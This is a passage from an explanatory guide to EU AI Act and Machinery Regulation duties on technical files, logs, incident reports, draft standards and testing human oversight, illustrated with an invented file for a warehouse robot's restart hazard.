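Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the provider must complete before sale, keep up to date and retain for ten years. Its readers are mainly authorities and notified bodies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's architecture, an assessment of the oversight measures it needs, any changes the provider has planned, and all test reports, dated and signed. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide and notified bodies must accept. Since July 2026, somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps,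 may use it too.

Under Article 13, the deployer's instructions for use must cover the system's limitations, the circumstances that could create risks, the oversight measures, maintenance, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can later identify dangerous situations and monitor how it operates. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

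*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. It classes 40 as mainly about processes, 20 as mainly about documents and 27 as directly about AI risks. None of the 12 requirements in Article 14, which covers human oversight, is classed as mainly about documents. A provider that reads only that article could therefore miss most of the paperwork that oversight involves. The classification is partly a matter of judgement, since the four people who made it came from the same institution and agreed least about which requirements concern AI risks.

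### The machinery file and its logs

Under Annex IV of the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer's technical file must list every safety requirement that applies to the machine, the measure that meets each one and any remaining risk. It must also contain test reports and the instructions. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. Authorities can demand the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The maker of the warehouse robot must therefore document some of its AI testing well before the delegated acts apply.

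| Record | Who must provide for it | Main readers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery technical file | Manufacturer | Authorities, notified bodies | 10 years after sale |
| Machinery instructions in digital form | Manufacturer | Deployers and their staff | The machine's expected lifetime, and at least 10 years |
| Log of interventions and safety software versions | Manufacturer, through the control system | Authorities | 5 years after the upload |
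| Data on safety decisions, for self-evolving machines | Manufacturer, through the control system | Authorities | 1 year after collection |
| AI Act technical documentation | Provider | Authorities, notified bodies | 10 years after sale |
| AI Act logs | Provider and deployer | Provider, deployer, authorities | 6 months |

These retention periods can be too short. If a worker claims compensation 14 months after an injury, the version log will still show which software the robot was running, but the data on why it moved may be gone. A manufacturer or deployer should therefore save all data from an incident immediately, whatever the minimum retention period.

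It is also unclear whether the five-year log has to include a supervisor's actions, because the Regulation does not define "intervention" and uses the word in more than one sense. In section 1.1.9 it means interference with hardware or software, but in section 3.2.4 it means a supervisor's response to a dangerous situation. Under the narrower, section 1.1.9 reading, the log would include a technician's change to the braking settings but not a supervisor's order to restart. A broader reading would include both. The narrower reading seems likelier, because the same rule also covers versions of safety software. The starting date is unclear too, because the five years run from an upload and a technician can change a setting without uploading anything. Article 12 of the AI Act covers a supervisor's orders more naturally, so a careful manufacturer would record them now.

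The Regulation requires both machinery logs "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to authorities. This wording probably limits the purpose of the legal duty without stopping a manufacturer from studying its own data to find faults. A separate operational log would avoid the question.

### Monitoring and accident reports

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after sale. In July 2026, the European Union dropped the idea of a compulsory template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A useful plan for the warehouse robot would set thresholds for investigation, such as a supervisor approving two restarts in a month while somebody was within reach of the arm.

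Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. It must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it (10 days for a death). The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A manufacturer that updates the software on all its robots right after an accident could overwrite the evidence.

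For medical devices, Article 73 requires reporting only of breaches of fundamental rights obligations, so the maker of a surgical robot reports injuries under medical device law.

The Machinery Regulation is weaker here until the delegated acts apply. A manufacturer must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that a machine does not comply with the rules and presents a risk, but it has no general duty to report accidents. It has to test samples of the machines it has sold only if the risks seem to warrant it. It might not hear about a near miss, because the Regulation does not require the logistics firm to report it, although the sales contract could.

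### Draft standards and the interim presumption

Standards should eventually explain how to meet these duties, but the one on oversight is unfinished. In February 2026, VDE still expected a single standard, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split it into three parts. Part 1 now covers only logging, and its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2, which covers transparency. Part 3 covers human oversight, and the German edition of its draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment from August until 7 October.

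DIN describes Part 3 as providing terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so Part 3 is unlikely to settle how many robots one person can supervise.

Related standards are at a similar stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went out for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Manufacturers can learn from these drafts, but following a draft gives them no presumption of conformity.

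EN 50742, on protecting machines against corruption, is further along, and IBF Solutions reports that it has reached the final draft stage. Corruption here means accidental or deliberate changes to hardware, software or data that could make a machine unsafe. The standard is meant to cover section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III and the related parts of section 1.2.1. According to the European Commission's draft minutes from April, the standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026 and wanted the Commission to cite it before January 2027. The Commission did not expect to postpone the legal requirements, so if the citation is late, manufacturers will have to meet them without the standard's presumption of conformity.

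According to the minutes, certificates that companies already hold under the old directive stay valid until they expire. The maker of the robot's laser scanner, for example, might hold one. If the new rules on cybersecurity or AI require a further examination, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only those points.

The 2026 amendment lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards or common specifications for high-risk AI until machinery has its own. This option will have little effect until the delegated acts apply and more AI standards appear, and it does not cover the general rules on brakes, stops or the supervisory function.

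The wording is unclear about when the shortcut ends. If the Commission cites a machinery standard on AI logging first, an authority might argue that the presumption has also ended for human oversight, even though no machinery standard covers it. Ending the presumption one subject at a time would make more sense. The European Union has also told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. Those standards could eventually make the shortcut unnecessary.

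### Why oversight is hard to test

Unlike a brake test, an oversight test measures a person, and its result can change with the person, display, workload or workplace. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* adds that nobody has clearly defined when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough or is sufficiently aware of automation bias. For risks such as unfairness, people may not even agree on which outputs are wrong.

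This problem is smaller for robots, because testers can establish whether a mannequin is in a robot's path. But real dangers are rare. If one restart in 10,000 is dangerous and a supervisor handles 60 restarts an hour, a realistic trial would include one dangerous restart about every 167 hours. Testers have to stage more, and people who expect dangers look harder for them. A good trial result therefore probably overstates how well the same people would do in normal work.

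### Checklists and trials

The same paper compares two approaches to testing. In the first, an auditor with a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is quick and cheap, but a firm could satisfy every item and still have an overseer who misses half the hazards. The list can also grow without end, since an auditor could ask about the overseer's skills, the length of their shifts and much else.

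In a trial, overseers work with the system for a set time while testers record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve. However, trials take time and expertise in studying people, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

The paper suggests combining checklists and trials, for instance by running a trial when a checklist gives no clear result. That seems too lenient for a robot near people, because a checklist can give a clear result while covering the wrong thing. A manufacturer should run a trial for every serious hazard that its risk assessment relies on a person to catch. A checklist is enough for matters such as whether the training took place.

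*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches legal requirements to ways of verifying them. It distinguishes controls, such as procedures and documentation, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its methods for human agency and oversight are controls, including the one for confirming that a person can take over at any time. Its check that the system can hand over to a person when it fails is also a control. The paper does list several tests for robustness, including deliberately causing faults in realistic conditions.

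Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as complete. Controls are also necessary because an investigator needs reliable logs. But a manufacturer could test oversight much as it tests robustness. For example, testers could freeze one robot's camera feed and time how long the supervisor takes to notice.

### A sample file for the warehouse robot

The following invented file traces one hazard. A robot loses its radio link and stops in an aisle. A worker climbs onto its base, above the laser scanner's plane, to free a jammed box. The link returns, and the supervisor orders the robot to start. This hazard suits human oversight because the robot is standing still and the supervisor has time to look.

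A weak file would contain only the sentence "An operator monitors the robot and intervenes if necessary." No test could contradict it, because it specifies no danger, time limit or result.

The manufacturer should not rely on the supervisor alone. Under section 1.2.2 of Annex III, an operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in a danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get away or prevent the start. In the sample, a weight switch on the base blocks the start, the supervisor's check is a second safeguard, and the robot sounds a warning for three seconds before it moves.

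| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The robot restarts with a worker on its base, and the arm crushes the worker. |
| Fallback | The robot stops within 1.7 metres of losing the link. It cannot start while the weight switch detects anyone on the base. |
| Supervisor's action | Check a live picture of the whole base before every start. If anyone is on it, or part of it is hidden, refuse the start and call a floor worker within 60 seconds. |
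| Test of the fallback | Cut the link 60 times at full speed with the heaviest load. Then place a 40-kilogram weight at 20 points on the base and order a start each time. Pass: every stop within 1.7 metres and no start. |
| Test of the supervisor's action | Twenty trained supervisors oversee six robots each for two hours. Each receives 33 requests to restart a robot, 3 of them with a mannequin on the base. Pass: all 60 dangerous starts refused, every call made within 60 seconds, and at least 95% of the 600 safe starts approved. |
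| Result | Fallback: passed. Supervisors, first round: 57 of 60 dangerous starts refused, failed. The camera did not show the back of the base. Second round, with the camera moved and 20 different supervisors: 60 of 60 refused, all calls on time, 582 of 600 safe starts approved, passed. |
| Log entry | 14:02:11.0 link lost. 14:02:12.5 standstill. 14:06:40 link restored, start requested. 14:06:58 supervisor 7 refuses; picture 0.2 seconds old, two other alerts waiting. 14:07:20 floor worker called. Software version 4.2. |
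| Instruction | Do not start a robot unless you can see its whole base in a live picture. One person may supervise at most six robots. |

During the supervisors' test, the testers disable the weight switch, which could otherwise hide a supervisor's mistake, and disconnect the motors. The pass mark for safe starts is also necessary, because a supervisor who refused every request would catch every mannequin but stop all work in the warehouse.

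The number of trials depends on how rare the manufacturer needs mistakes to be. If supervisors really missed one person in 20, they would get through 60 trials without a miss about 5% of the time. Sixty clean trials are therefore fairly good evidence that the miss rate is below 5%, but showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean trials. Showing a rate below 5% while allowing one miss would take 93 trials. These figures assume that every trial is independent, which is not quite true when each person takes part in three.

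A 5% miss rate would be far too high for a safeguard working alone. But if the weight switch fails once in 10,000 times, and the two failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail together once in 200,000 dangerous starts. Each round of the trial takes 40 hours of supervisors' time, which is modest for a product that the manufacturer sells to many warehouses.

The failed first round also belongs in the file, because it led to a better camera position. In addition, a manufacturer that reported only its successes could repeat the trial until it passed. With a true miss rate of 5%, ten attempts would give it about a 38% chance of at least one round with no misses.

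The limit of six robots per supervisor comes from the conditions of the trial, so the logistics firm would need two supervisors for its twelve robots. The European Union prohibits sales literature that contradicts the instructions on health and safety, such as a brochure promising that one person can supervise forty of these robots. The robot's design must also let users test its safety functions where applicable, so the instructions could include a monthly check of the weight switch.

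### After a software update

Suppose the manufacturer later releases version 4.3, which makes the learned controller faster. The robot must record the change and be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. The manufacturer must then decide whether its old evidence still applies.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an update that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, although the robot must still meet the safety requirements. An unplanned change, such as the logistics firm installing another company's controller, is substantial only if it adds to the danger and requires either guards or protective devices that need changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If the new controller takes corners too fast and the firm can fix this by lowering the speed limit, the change is probably not substantial.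 If the robot needs a second scanner connected to its safety controls, the change probably is substantial, in which case the firm takes on the manufacturer's duties.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the documentation at the first assessment. The maker of a surgical robot therefore has good reason to describe likely updates early. If a notified body has approved a design, the manufacturer must also tell that body about changes that may affect conformity.

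None of these rules determines which tests to repeat. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* leaves open whether firms should repeat trials after every update or change of staff. Repeating everything each month would be expensive and would discourage useful fixes. The manufacturer could instead link each test to the parts of the system that its result depends on:

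| What the update changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Braking or the time allowed for a lost link | The stopping test on a real robot |
| The weight switch or its software | The test with weights on the base |
| The camera view or the display | The supervisors' trial |
| The number or wording of alerts | The supervisors' trial |
| Route planning only | Simulations and tests with deliberate faults, followed by a check of how often alerts occur |

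The last row is easy to overlook because better route planning can change the supervisor's job without changing the display. If version 4.3 cuts alerts from five an hour per robot to one, supervisors will have more time for each alert but less practice, and they may come to trust the robot too much. The manufacturer could install the update on two of the twelve robots first, compare the logs for a month, and repeat the supervisors' trial if they have begun approving restarts after only glancing at the picture.
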